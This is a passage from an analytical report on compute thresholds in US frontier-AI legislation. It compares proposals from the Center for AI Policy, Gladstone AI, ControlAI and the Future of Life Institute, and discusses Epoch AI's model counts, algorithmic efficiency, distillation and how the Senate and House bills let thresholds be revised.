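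At Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, which is 14 times the executive order's threshold and 1,400 times CAIP's own threshold from the year before. Under the new test, the start-up in the example would have no obligations, whatever its model scored on any benchmark. The test is simple and protects small companies, but it would miss a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous, which the medium tier was meant to catch.

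The main check would come just before deployment, when independent auditors would have to certify that a model had sufficient safeguards against catastrophe. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing a permit, or block the release if it was not satisfied. The bill would address harm during training mainly through its other provisions, which included security standards for the largest data centres and emergency powers, now with compensation for innocent parties.

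CAIP also narrowed the other duties. Private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. By Chilson's account, the 2024 model bill would have made it a crime to buy or transport a single covered chip without the right form. The new reporting rule applied to wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter.

Green-Lowe explained the redesign mostly in political terms. He called the new scheme "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. CAIP's representatives had also found that when they raised a ban or a pause on superintelligence research with congressional staff, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended, whereas proposing mandatory audits led to further invitations. He thought the policies were already as strong as CAIP could make them without losing its audience.

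He also had a substantive reason for making audits compulsory. Some companies already hired outside evaluators, but often gave them little time and only an early version of a model. Evaluators had to accept these terms because the companies could turn them away. If a company could not release its model without a satisfactory audit, the auditor could insist on proper access. Private auditors would still have some reason to please their clients, so the scheme would depend on government staff being able to recognise a poor audit.

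### No sponsor, and the end of CAIP

Neither bill appears to have found a sponsor in Congress. Chilson noted in 2024 that the first had none, and Green-Lowe did not mention a sponsor for either when he reviewed CAIP's achievements in 2025. CAIP had hoped that members would at least borrow from its work. In *Model Legislation*, it acknowledged that the 2025 bill was ambitious by congressional standards, described it as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity, and offered any part of it to congressional offices without asking for credit.

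That offer makes CAIP's influence hard to trace. According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their AI bills, including changes that would have given a safety office more power and kept its officials financially independent. He would not identify the offices, and none of those bills passed. A July 2026 House bill would have the government license independent organisations to verify the largest developers (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). This resembles CAIP's use of outside auditors, but nothing shows that the idea came from CAIP.

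By then CAIP had closed, having failed to raise enough money in 2025. It had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years, with an average of about six full-time-equivalent staff. In spring 2025, Green-Lowe told potential donors that CAIP would have to shut down within 30 days unless it raised more money. He argued that people worried about AI risk spent too much on research and too little on persuading legislators. CAIP had also made mistakes, particularly in hiring too quickly and choosing people who did not suit their roles.

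## How did the Gladstone and ControlAI plans set several compute limits?

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill used training compute only to separate its two lowest tiers. Two months earlier, Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government staff on AI, completed a plan that set a separate compute threshold for each tier above the lowest and made the highest tier a ban. The plan also included a method for setting such limits. The campaign group ControlAI set one limit for training runs and another for data centres.

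### Gladstone's action plan

The State Department commissioned the plan in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI laboratories. Its first page has a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, not those of the department or the US government.

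Harris and colleagues worried that people would use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers would lose control of it. They wanted the executive branch to impose interim safeguards within one to three years. Congress would then create a permanent agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, to write rules and issue licences.

The agency would set two main limits. A company would need government permission to train and deploy a model above the lower limit, and training a model above the higher limit would be illegal. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban, because its policy was to attach reporting and other duties to compute thresholds, not to outlaw training.

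### From a breakout timeline to a compute limit

Harris and colleagues based the choice of limits on a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a state-of-the-art model from scratch. Nuclear experts use a similar measure for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Officials first decide how much warning they need to respond to a threat, then set limits that should give them at least that much.

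The plan's worked example has a target of 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent, under worst-case assumptions. The executive summary gives the target without the arithmetic, but a simplified calculation, with figures that are not Gladstone's, shows how the method works:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ useful operations per second

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, used an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. To do that in 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, an actor would need to perform 4.4 × 10^17 useful operations per second. An H100 chip performs 8 × 10^14 per second under Jack Clark's assumptions, so about 550 chips would be enough. A government that wanted 18 months' warning would have to stop unlicensed actors from assembling more chips than that.

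The limit on chips implies a limit on training runs. In one month, 550 chips can perform about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If companies could carry out much larger runs without a licence, they would buy more chips to finish those runs in a reasonable time, and the extra chips would shorten the breakout timeline. A licence requirement for runs above 1.2 × 10^24 operations would therefore match a limit of 550 chips. Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, later explained that its numbers showed how to calculate "self-consistent" licensing thresholds.

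Both limits would be lower under worst-case assumptions. If the actor's algorithms were three times as efficient, about 185 chips would be enough, and the matching training limit would be 4 × 10^23 operations. Doubling the warning time to three years would further reduce both limits by half.

These limits could not have provided 18 months' warning about the largest companies, which already had far more chips. One reader of Mowshowitz's post estimated that Meta could put 10^27 operations into a single model within a year using half of its 350,000 H100s. At that rate, it could have trained a GPT-4 equivalent in about eight days. For companies like Meta, the government would have had to rely on licences and inspections instead.

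A breakout timeline also measures how fast someone could match an existing model, which matters only if that model is worth keeping from them. In a companion survey, Gladstone AI found it plausible that the generation of models after GPT-4, trained at the next level of computational scale, would create risks like those of weapons of mass destruction. Harris and colleagues wanted to make even GPT-4 hard to match, as a margin of safety, because they thought the harm could be severe and irreversible.

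### The four example tiers

In the plan's example, as Mowshowitz describes it, Tier 2 begins at 10^23 operations, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. Tier 1 covers all smaller models, and Mowshowitz presumed that developers could publish their weights.

A Tier 2 developer would have to check its model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. A score of 70 per cent would move the model into Tier 3. The Center for AI Policy's bill had a similar benchmark rule, but Gladstone's example also set a compute threshold for Tier 3.

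The main concern in Tier 3 was that someone would obtain the weights. Harris and colleagues called a leak at this level "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". The developer would have to protect the weights and presumably could not publish them. The government permission that TIME described also fits this tier. A developer with a smaller model could volunteer for the Tier 3 rules in return for protection from strict liability. Mowshowitz saw this as a possible alternative to very low thresholds, because developers would decide whether a model was dangerous and pay if they were wrong.

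Harris and colleagues proposed banning Tier 4 models because they considered the risk of losing control of such models too high. Accounts differ on whether the ban would have covered models like GPT-4. TIME reported that the example threshold for the ban was just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Mowshowitz placed both models inside Tier 4, which would have made it illegal to train another GPT-4, and estimated that GPT-4 used about twice the tier's minimum compute. OpenAI had not published the real figure, so the two accounts may rest on different estimates.

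### Examples or proposals?

Mowshowitz at first treated the numbers as Gladstone's recommendations and criticised them as far too low. Harris corrected him in a comment under the post, writing that all the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations" and that the plan stated this in several places. He said the field was changing too quickly for any fixed number to stay current, which was also why Gladstone wanted to give the regulator broad freedom to set its own thresholds.

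Mowshowitz accepted the correction but replied that the warning needed to appear wherever readers might see the numbers on their own. Even then, he expected people to treat the examples as proposals, and he thought they would be partly right. He thought an example should be a number that its author would actually choose.

Harris was right about the status of the numbers, and the executive summary also states that regulators should set their own. But Mowshowitz's point about presentation is fair. A method that can produce almost any limit is of little use to legislators until someone chooses the inputs, and Gladstone's choices led to a ban at or near the level of models the public was already using.

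Gladstone again asked for tiered licensing in a June 2024 guide for Congress, this time covering model developers, hardware providers and data centres. In its announcement, Gladstone AI (2024) gave no compute figures but argued that developers should demonstrate a model's safety before they begin developing it. This raises the same difficulty as the Center for AI Policy's training permit.

### How low should a first limit be?

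Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that regulators were very unlikely ever to lower a threshold, so they had to start well below the level that seemed right for current algorithms, perhaps low enough to exclude GPT-4. The reader expected many people to find such a limit ridiculous, and thought that compute rules might gain only a few years.

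Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today and that the requirement halves every year. After three years, it takes 1.25 × 10^25. A limit meant to last all three years would have to start at that level, an eighth of today's requirement, and in the meantime it would restrict many models that do not have the ability.

Another reader added that a legal limit would itself make algorithms improve faster, since researchers would have a new reason to use fewer operations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. The reader's point supports revising the limit often more than starting with a low one, because a lower limit gives more companies a reason to use fewer operations.

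Mowshowitz supported the tier structure but wanted to negotiate the thresholds. He would have started Tier 2 at 10^24 operations and Tier 3 no lower than 10^25, though he thought 10^26 was more likely in practice. He thought a ban could realistically start no lower than 10^27, and more likely at 10^28. He placed GPT-3.5 a little under halfway through Gladstone's Tier 3 on a logarithmic scale, and doubted that a leak of it would do much harm.

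Mowshowitz also had practical objections to a ban at 10^25. He argued that the government would have to either force companies to withdraw models like GPT-4 or leave those models with a permanent monopoly. Development would move abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries, and other governments would be less willing to sign a treaty with such strict limits. He conceded that his own numbers would fail if superintelligence needed only about as much compute as existing models used, but he thought preparing for that case would be too great a burden on the world.

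Gladstone's plan included ways to respond to better algorithms. According to TIME, the agency could lower the limit if it found dangerous capabilities in existing models, or raise it once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe. It could also consider blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient. Harris and colleagues admitted that this might harm the American AI industry and be unfeasible, and that compute controls might eventually stop working.

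The argument for starting low depends on the assumption that regulators will never reduce a limit. In comments on California's AI policy, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) also assumed that any threshold will become obsolete, but argued for definitions that officials can update quickly, regularly and easily. Legal power to lower a limit may not be enough, however, because companies that have already invested in larger models would fight a lower limit, while few of them would object to a higher one. Some allowance for future progress is therefore sensible, but it is much easier to defend for registration or testing than for a ban, which would prohibit harmless models from the first day.

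### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, into an independent regulator called the US AI Security Institute. A bipartisan panel of commissioners would lead it, and fees from AI companies could fund it. The three licences in ControlAI's "three-tiered licensing system" cover different activities rather than successive bands of training compute.

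**The training licence** would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Senate bills. Clark estimates that a training run of that size costs about $7 million. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that became too dangerous.

**The compute licence** would apply to cloud companies and data centres operating above 10^17 operations per second. This speed is a thousandth of the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. The brief does not specify whether ControlAI meant theoretical peak speed. If so, 50 to 100 H100s would reach it, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Licensees would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

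The two limits are related in much the same way as Gladstone's. At 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre at the speed limit would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations, so nobody could secretly train a model with that much compute in a single unlicensed facility within a useful time. A GPT-4 equivalent would take more than 16 years, compared with Gladstone's target of 18 months. The large margin would help if someone combined several small facilities or found a better algorithm, but such a low speed limit would also bring many ordinary data centres into a licensing scheme for frontier AI.

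**The application licence** has no compute limit of its own. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would have to declare the product's purpose and intended sector. A start-up that adapted a licensed model to answer tax questions would need a licence, however little computing it did. Approval would be automatic for an application that was substantially similar to a licensed one and had no significant new capabilities. The product would still need any approval its sector required. ControlAI wanted to stop companies from building a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for only one narrow use.

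### Prohibitions at any level of compute

ControlAI would also give the regulator power to enforce four prohibitions, which would apply even to models below the limits:

- **Superintelligence.** AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- **Unbounded AI.** Developers would need a robust safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for a system's capabilities of concern. The brief actually forbids such systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is the reverse of what ControlAI must have intended.
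- **Environmental breakout.** AI must not escape its designated environment. It must not access outside systems either, even with permission, if the regulator considers that access unsafe.
- **AI improving AI.** AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.

The last prohibition is very broad because developers routinely use existing models to write code and produce training data for new ones, and the brief has no exception for this work. It would also be hard to enforce below 10^25 operations, where developers would not have to apply for a training licence. Officials would need to learn about a prohibited model in some other way, perhaps from a data centre's customer records or an employee.

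ControlAI's figures are real proposals, unlike Gladstone's, but an AI Security Board would define the key thresholds and could presumably change those figures. The board could also order the shutdown of dangerous models.

### The Future of Life Institute's levels

In June 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* recommended that Congress require an independent audit and a distribution licence for advanced general-purpose models. It gives 10^25 operations as an example of a threshold. A model would also qualify if it exceeded 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion training tokens or a set benchmark score.

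The alternative criteria would make the scheme much stricter than the compute threshold alone. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, a fourteenth of the compute threshold, but it would need a licence because of its token count. The institute wanted lighter requirements for less capable systems, but set numerical thresholds for only one level.

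The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure*, published in October 2023, set out two compute levels. A national authority would have to approve a developer's safety plan before training at 10^26 operations. At 10^27, an international agency would take over, and the developer would have to prove mathematically that the model met its safety specifications.

### The levels compared

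| Plan | Level | Main duty or restriction | Status of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone, Tier 1 | Below 10^23 operations | Open release presumably allowed | Illustration |
| Gladstone, Tier 2 | From 10^23 | Check the model's MMLU score | Illustration |
| Gladstone, Tier 3 | From 10^24, or 70 per cent on MMLU | Obtain permission to train and deploy; protect the weights | Illustration |
| Gladstone, Tier 4 | From 10^25 | Training prohibited | Illustration |
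| ControlAI, training licence | Above 10^25 | Submit a risk plan with shutdown procedures | Proposal |
| ControlAI, compute licence | Above 10^17 operations per second | Track hardware and verify customers | Proposal |
| ControlAI, application licence | Any product built on a licensed model | Declare purpose and sector | No compute number |
| ControlAI, prohibitions | Any model | Four banned kinds of system or behaviour | No compute number |
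| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Above 10^25, or any one of the other tests | Pass an independent audit and obtain a distribution licence | Illustration |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | 10^26 | National approval of the safety plan and of limits on risk | Proposal, not addressed to Congress |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | 10^27 | International approval and mathematical proof of safety | Proposal, not addressed to Congress |

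## Which models would the thresholds have caught?

No known model had reached 10^26 operations when Senator Romney's group published its framework in April 2024, or when it introduced S. 5616 that December. At least two had passed the threshold by September 2025, when Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938. Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so these counts come from outside estimates.

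### Counting the models

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public list of training compute estimates. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. It graded nine of the estimates as high-precision, mostly because the developer had published the numbers of parameters and training tokens. It graded another 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative.

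For many closed models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open model, at 4.6 × 10^24 operations, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. A regulator would not need such estimates, since developers would report their own totals. The estimates are a bigger problem for researchers, who cannot use compute figures inferred from a model's abilities to test how closely compute tracks ability.

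Sorting the list by the date on which each developer announced its model, and adding Grok 4, gives these counts:

| | April 2024 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | None | None | Grok-3 and Grok 4, possibly Claude Opus 4 |
| Above 10^25 | 11 models from 7 developers | 21 models from 11 developers | At least 33 models from 12 developers |
| Open-weight models above 10^25 | None | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 | The same three and Grok-2 |

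The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, with a high-precision estimate of 4.6 × 10^26. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, four weeks after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, so the order's general threshold lapsed before any publicly known model above it was released. But xAI probably did most of the training while the order was in force, since a run of that size takes about 67 days on 100,000 H100 chips at Jack Clark's rate.

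Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations is speculative, and the likely range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes values below the 10^26 threshold. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but if that estimate is too low by an average-sized error, GPT-4.5 is above the threshold too.

The Center for AI Policy's threshold of 10^24 operations was much closer to the compute that developers ordinarily used. Falcon 180B, which an Abu Dhabi institute released openly in 2023, exceeded it with about 3.8 × 10^24. So did Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10^24), which Meta released two days after the Romney group sent its letter. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B (7.9 × 10^24) and DeepSeek-V3 (about 3.3 × 10^24), both released before the end of 2024, also exceeded it. Epoch AI's figures for the neighbouring compute levels suggest that between 33 and about 324 models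 were above 10^24 in mid-2025.

Only projections are available for late 2026. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models to exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 under more cautious assumptions and 80 under more aggressive ones. Its forecasts have run slightly ahead of events before; it had earlier calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if growth continued at fourfold a year.

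In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, though larger runs may exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, which would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 by now. It also estimates that xAI's biggest data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At Clark's rate, that data centre could perform 10^26 operations in 23 hours. The newest models from the largest companies are therefore very probably above the threshold, but how far above is unknown.

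### Better algorithms and data

A compute threshold counts operations regardless of how well a developer uses them. To measure how much the same number of operations now achieves, Patel and Han trained small models for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) on different combinations of published model recipes and public data sets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold.

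If those gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year and 3.5-fold every two years. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train when a law passes would need about 2.8 × 10^25 two years later, and the law would no longer cover it.

These experiments used ten million times less compute than the threshold, so the rate is only a rough guide. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, because they have spare capacity. They also think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that an efficiency figure does not capture.

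None of the bills would adjust the count for any of this. S. 2938 comes closest. It would require the Energy Secretary's plan for Congress to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, but the plan would not change which models the bill covers.

S. 2938 might not have covered GPT-5, a leading model. OpenAI released GPT-5 as its new flagship in August 2025, seven weeks before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill. Epoch AI judged that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations and GPT-5 took fewer, GPT-5 would have fallen below the bill's threshold.

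### What METR's figures add

More recent evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any further training. Researchers often express it as "perplexity", roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

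METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity would fall by 4 per cent over two years at the old rate and by 27 per cent at the new one.

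The models in the data also differ in how much compute OpenAI spent on them, so this does not show a sevenfold rise in efficiency. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that two ordinary causes coincided: OpenAI finally scaled up pretraining after failing to for two years, and two years of accumulated research went into its models. A compute threshold would register any improvement that came from larger runs, but improvement from research would mean that the same threshold now corresponds to a more capable model.

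Neither share is public. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a METR employee, speaking personally, thought that compute efficiency was a very large part of the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was a result of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts that, but OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

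In reinforcement learning, a developer has a pretrained model attempt problems and adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The gains can be very large. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress in between came from training after pretraining and the switch to models that reason before answering.

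The bills would count these operations. S. 5616 refers to the "total quantity" of compute used in training, and reinforcement learning is training by any ordinary meaning. S. 2938 covers a system "trained using" the required amount. The bill's loose definition of computing power helps here because it includes running models, and reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to produce attempts. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 threshold applied to the "final training run", so a developer could have argued that reinforcement learning was a separate run.

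A threshold that counts reinforcement learning operations could still miss large gains in ability, because a unit of compute may add far more ability when used for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. A developer with a base model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations could add 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and get a much more capable model that is still well below the threshold.

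Leaving those operations out would be worse. Heim and Koessler preferred to leave them out, but when they wrote, later training added very little to the total. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses limits based on pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Lorica, one of Anthropic's concerns is that such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A compute threshold that counted only pretraining would create the same incentive.

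### Distillation

A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Neither Senate bill mentions it. The obvious reading is that each model's training compute counts separately, so the large model's compute does not count toward the small model's total.

Suppose a model with 1.5 trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations at two operations per parameter per token. A smaller model with 70 billion parameters then trains on 15 trillion tokens, including that trillion, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Even if a regulator added the two figures, the total would be less than a tenth of the threshold. Adding the large model's own training would put the smaller model over the threshold, but the same rule would cover almost any model whose developer had used AI-generated text.

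This would have left a gap in S. 5616. If the Commerce Department's office had prohibited the release of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the company could have distilled much of the model's knowledge into a smaller one and released that without a review.

### Computation while answering

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so the same model can do better if it runs for longer. S. 5616 would not count this compute, because it is not used for training, and S. 2938 probably would not either.

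Counting inference compute toward the threshold would make little difference. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 100,000 tokens before answering performs about 2 × 10^16 operations. It would have to answer five billion questions this way to reach 10^26. A lifetime total is the wrong measure of how much compute a model can use on one question. A benchmark rule like the Center for AI Policy's could detect the improvement from longer reasoning, provided that evaluators let the model reason for as long as users would.

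It is unclear how much of recent progress comes from longer reasoning and how much from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that developers expanded both within the same few months. It found that progress then sped up on three of its four measures, the exception being a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

### How far the threshold drifts in two years

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score, so it can express some of these effects in the same unit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. At that rate, changes made after pretraining would add 13.8 points over two years.

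Better pretraining adds to this. Among non-reasoning models, the index rose by about 6 points a year. Frontier compute was growing fivefold a year and, by Patel and Han's figures, efficiency was growing 1.9-fold, which together make a 9.4-fold increase. If a 9.4-fold increase is worth about 6 points, two years of efficiency gains are worth about 3.4 points.

A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations would therefore score about 17 points higher at the end of the two years than at the start. The best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so 17 points is more than a year of progress at the frontier. At the rate before reasoning models, it would be nearly three years of progress.

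Ivanov's margin of error alone gives a range of 13 to 21 points, and he is unsure whether his result holds for closed models. The calculation also somewhat overstates the drift, because some of the gain after pretraining came from using more operations for reinforcement learning, and those would count toward the 10^26. But even half of 17 points would be a large change for a threshold that Congress might not update for years.

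A threshold based on perplexity, which Pachocki favours as a shared measure, would reflect improvements in algorithms and data that a compute count misses. It would still miss all improvements made after pretraining, and Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Perplexity is also easier to fake than compute. Ivanov notes that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable.

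### Harmless models above the threshold

The opposite complaint is that a fixed threshold covers more models each year as training compute grows, including many that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's middle projection is that 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise the threshold or cope with a large number of models.

Some models above the threshold may not stand out even now. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better algorithms. S. 2938 would certainly have covered Grok 4 but might not have covered GPT-5.

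Heim and Koessler reply that compute should only be a first filter, and that evaluation should decide what happens next. How well this works depends on the number of evaluations. Epoch AI's projection implies about 20 new models above 10^26 during 2026. If each took the full 90 days allowed by S. 5616, the office would have about five under review at any time, with ten specialists for each if it hired all 50 that it could hire outside the civil service rules. Between 2027 and 2030, the projection implies about 68 new models a year. The office would then have about 17 under review at once, with about three specialists for each, which is thin but not unreasonable. The bill also covers everyone who fine-tunes a large model. That would strain the office much more, and Epoch AI's projection leaves those versions out.

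The reply does not work when crossing the threshold brings a ban. Gladstone AI's illustrative limit of 10^25 would have outlawed training any of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, including some that anyone could already download. With a ban at that level, covering harmless models is the larger error.

The 2026 evidence suggests the opposite for the Senate bills. Evaluators would never test a dangerous model below 10^26, whereas they can clear a harmless one above it after a test and some delay. Open-weight models are the main worry because nobody can recall them. None of those on Epoch AI's list reached 10^26. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token would need about 330 trillion training tokens to get there, about 21 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight reasoning models have been gaining 13.3 points a year, almost as fast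 as the frontier as a whole.

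## How could the numbers be changed, and what replaced them in later bills?

The power to change the threshold matters almost as much as the threshold, because a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today may take far fewer in two years. The two Senate bills left that power with Congress. House members who drafted frontier AI bills in 2026 kept the 10^26 figure and, in the later of their two texts, let an official raise it. They used company finances to decide which developers would have the heaviest duties.

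### Moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27

Suppose officials conclude that models just above 10^26 have become ordinary, and want a threshold ten times as high.

Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress recommended changes, "if any", at least every two years. Only Congress could have changed the number, by passing a new law, even though the provision is headed "Alternate definition". The Secretary would have had to base any recommendation on AI models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Officials could have argued that models between 10^26 and 10^27 no longer posed such risks, but not simply that they had too many models to review.

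Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could write a rule with a new definition at any time. The rule would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires the same votes and presidential signature as a bill. S. 2938 sets no deadline for that vote and no special procedure to avoid a Senate filibuster, so this route is hardly easier than the one in S. 5616. Its main advantage is that Congress would have a finished text to accept or reject. The Secretary could also propose dropping compute, because the power covers the whole definition.

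The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have let an agency change a threshold by regulation before Congress acted. The bill had no threshold at 10^26, so the nearest equivalent is a move from 10^24 to 10^25. Congress could have stopped the change only by passing a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. If Congress did nothing, the new threshold would apply, whereas under S. 2938 the old one would remain.

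The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July 2026, would also let an official raise the threshold by regulation, for example from 10^26 to 10^27, without a vote in Congress. The official would publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule, which could take effect no sooner than 180 days later. Lowering the threshold would require a new law.

| | Who could change the threshold | Role of Congress | Direction | Schedule |
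|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Congress, with advice from the Commerce Secretary | Must pass a law | Either | Advice at least every two years |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Energy Secretary and Congress together | Must approve the rule by joint resolution | Either | None |
| Center for AI Policy (2024) | New agency | May reject the rule | Either, though courts would find it harder to undo a stricter rule | Yearly review |
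| FRONTIER Act (2026) | New under secretary in the Commerce Department | May reject an increase; must pass a law for a decrease | Up only | Review at least every two years |

### Speed, democratic control and the courts

An agency can hire specialists and revise a rule without 60 votes in the Senate. A definition enacted by Congress is slower to change, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out. Congress can combine these approaches by enacting a basic definition and letting an agency fill in and update the details.

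A company could challenge an agency's new threshold by arguing, for example, that the agency had misread the statute. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice called *Chevron* deference, but the Supreme Court ended it in 2024. The company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance.

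Finally, it could argue that Congress had given away its power to legislate. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2024) explains that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have applied this test leniently, although some commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten it. A law that gives the agency specific guidance is safer from this challenge than one that leaves the agency to make policy itself.

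The Center for AI Policy's bill would have been the most exposed to these challenges, since it left nearly all the rules for its top tier to the agency. A definition under S. 2938 would be the least exposed, because Congress would have approved it by law. The FRONTIER Act falls in between because it specifies which numbers the under secretary may change and which factors the official must consider, including better algorithms, cheaper hardware and inflation.

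Companies also worry about unexpected changes, and legislators worry that an agency will extend a law to things they never meant to regulate. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of LawAI address both concerns in comments the institute published in April 2025. They suggest predictable reviews, adequate notice and a purpose clause. The clause might limit future changes to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk.

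The FRONTIER Act goes further and rules out lowering the threshold at all. This gives companies certainty, but it makes little sense given the instruction to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The under secretary could find that models below 10^26 were dangerous but would have no power to cover them. It would be better to let the under secretary move the threshold in either direction within limits, for example down to 10^25 after showing that models at that level posed a catastrophic risk.

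### What else could a law count?

LawAI's comments give seven considerations for choosing a criterion. Three came from the California policy report that Arnold and Bernardo were reviewing, and they proposed the other four:

- **Determination time:** when can anyone tell whether a model is covered?
- **Measurability:** how easily can the developer work out the figure?
- **External verifiability:** can someone outside the company check it?
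- **Risk-tracking:** how closely does it follow the danger that the law addresses?
- **Resilience to circumvention:** how hard is it to evade?
- **Clarity:** can a company predict whether the law will apply to it?
- **Flexibility:** will it stay accurate, or at least be easy to update?

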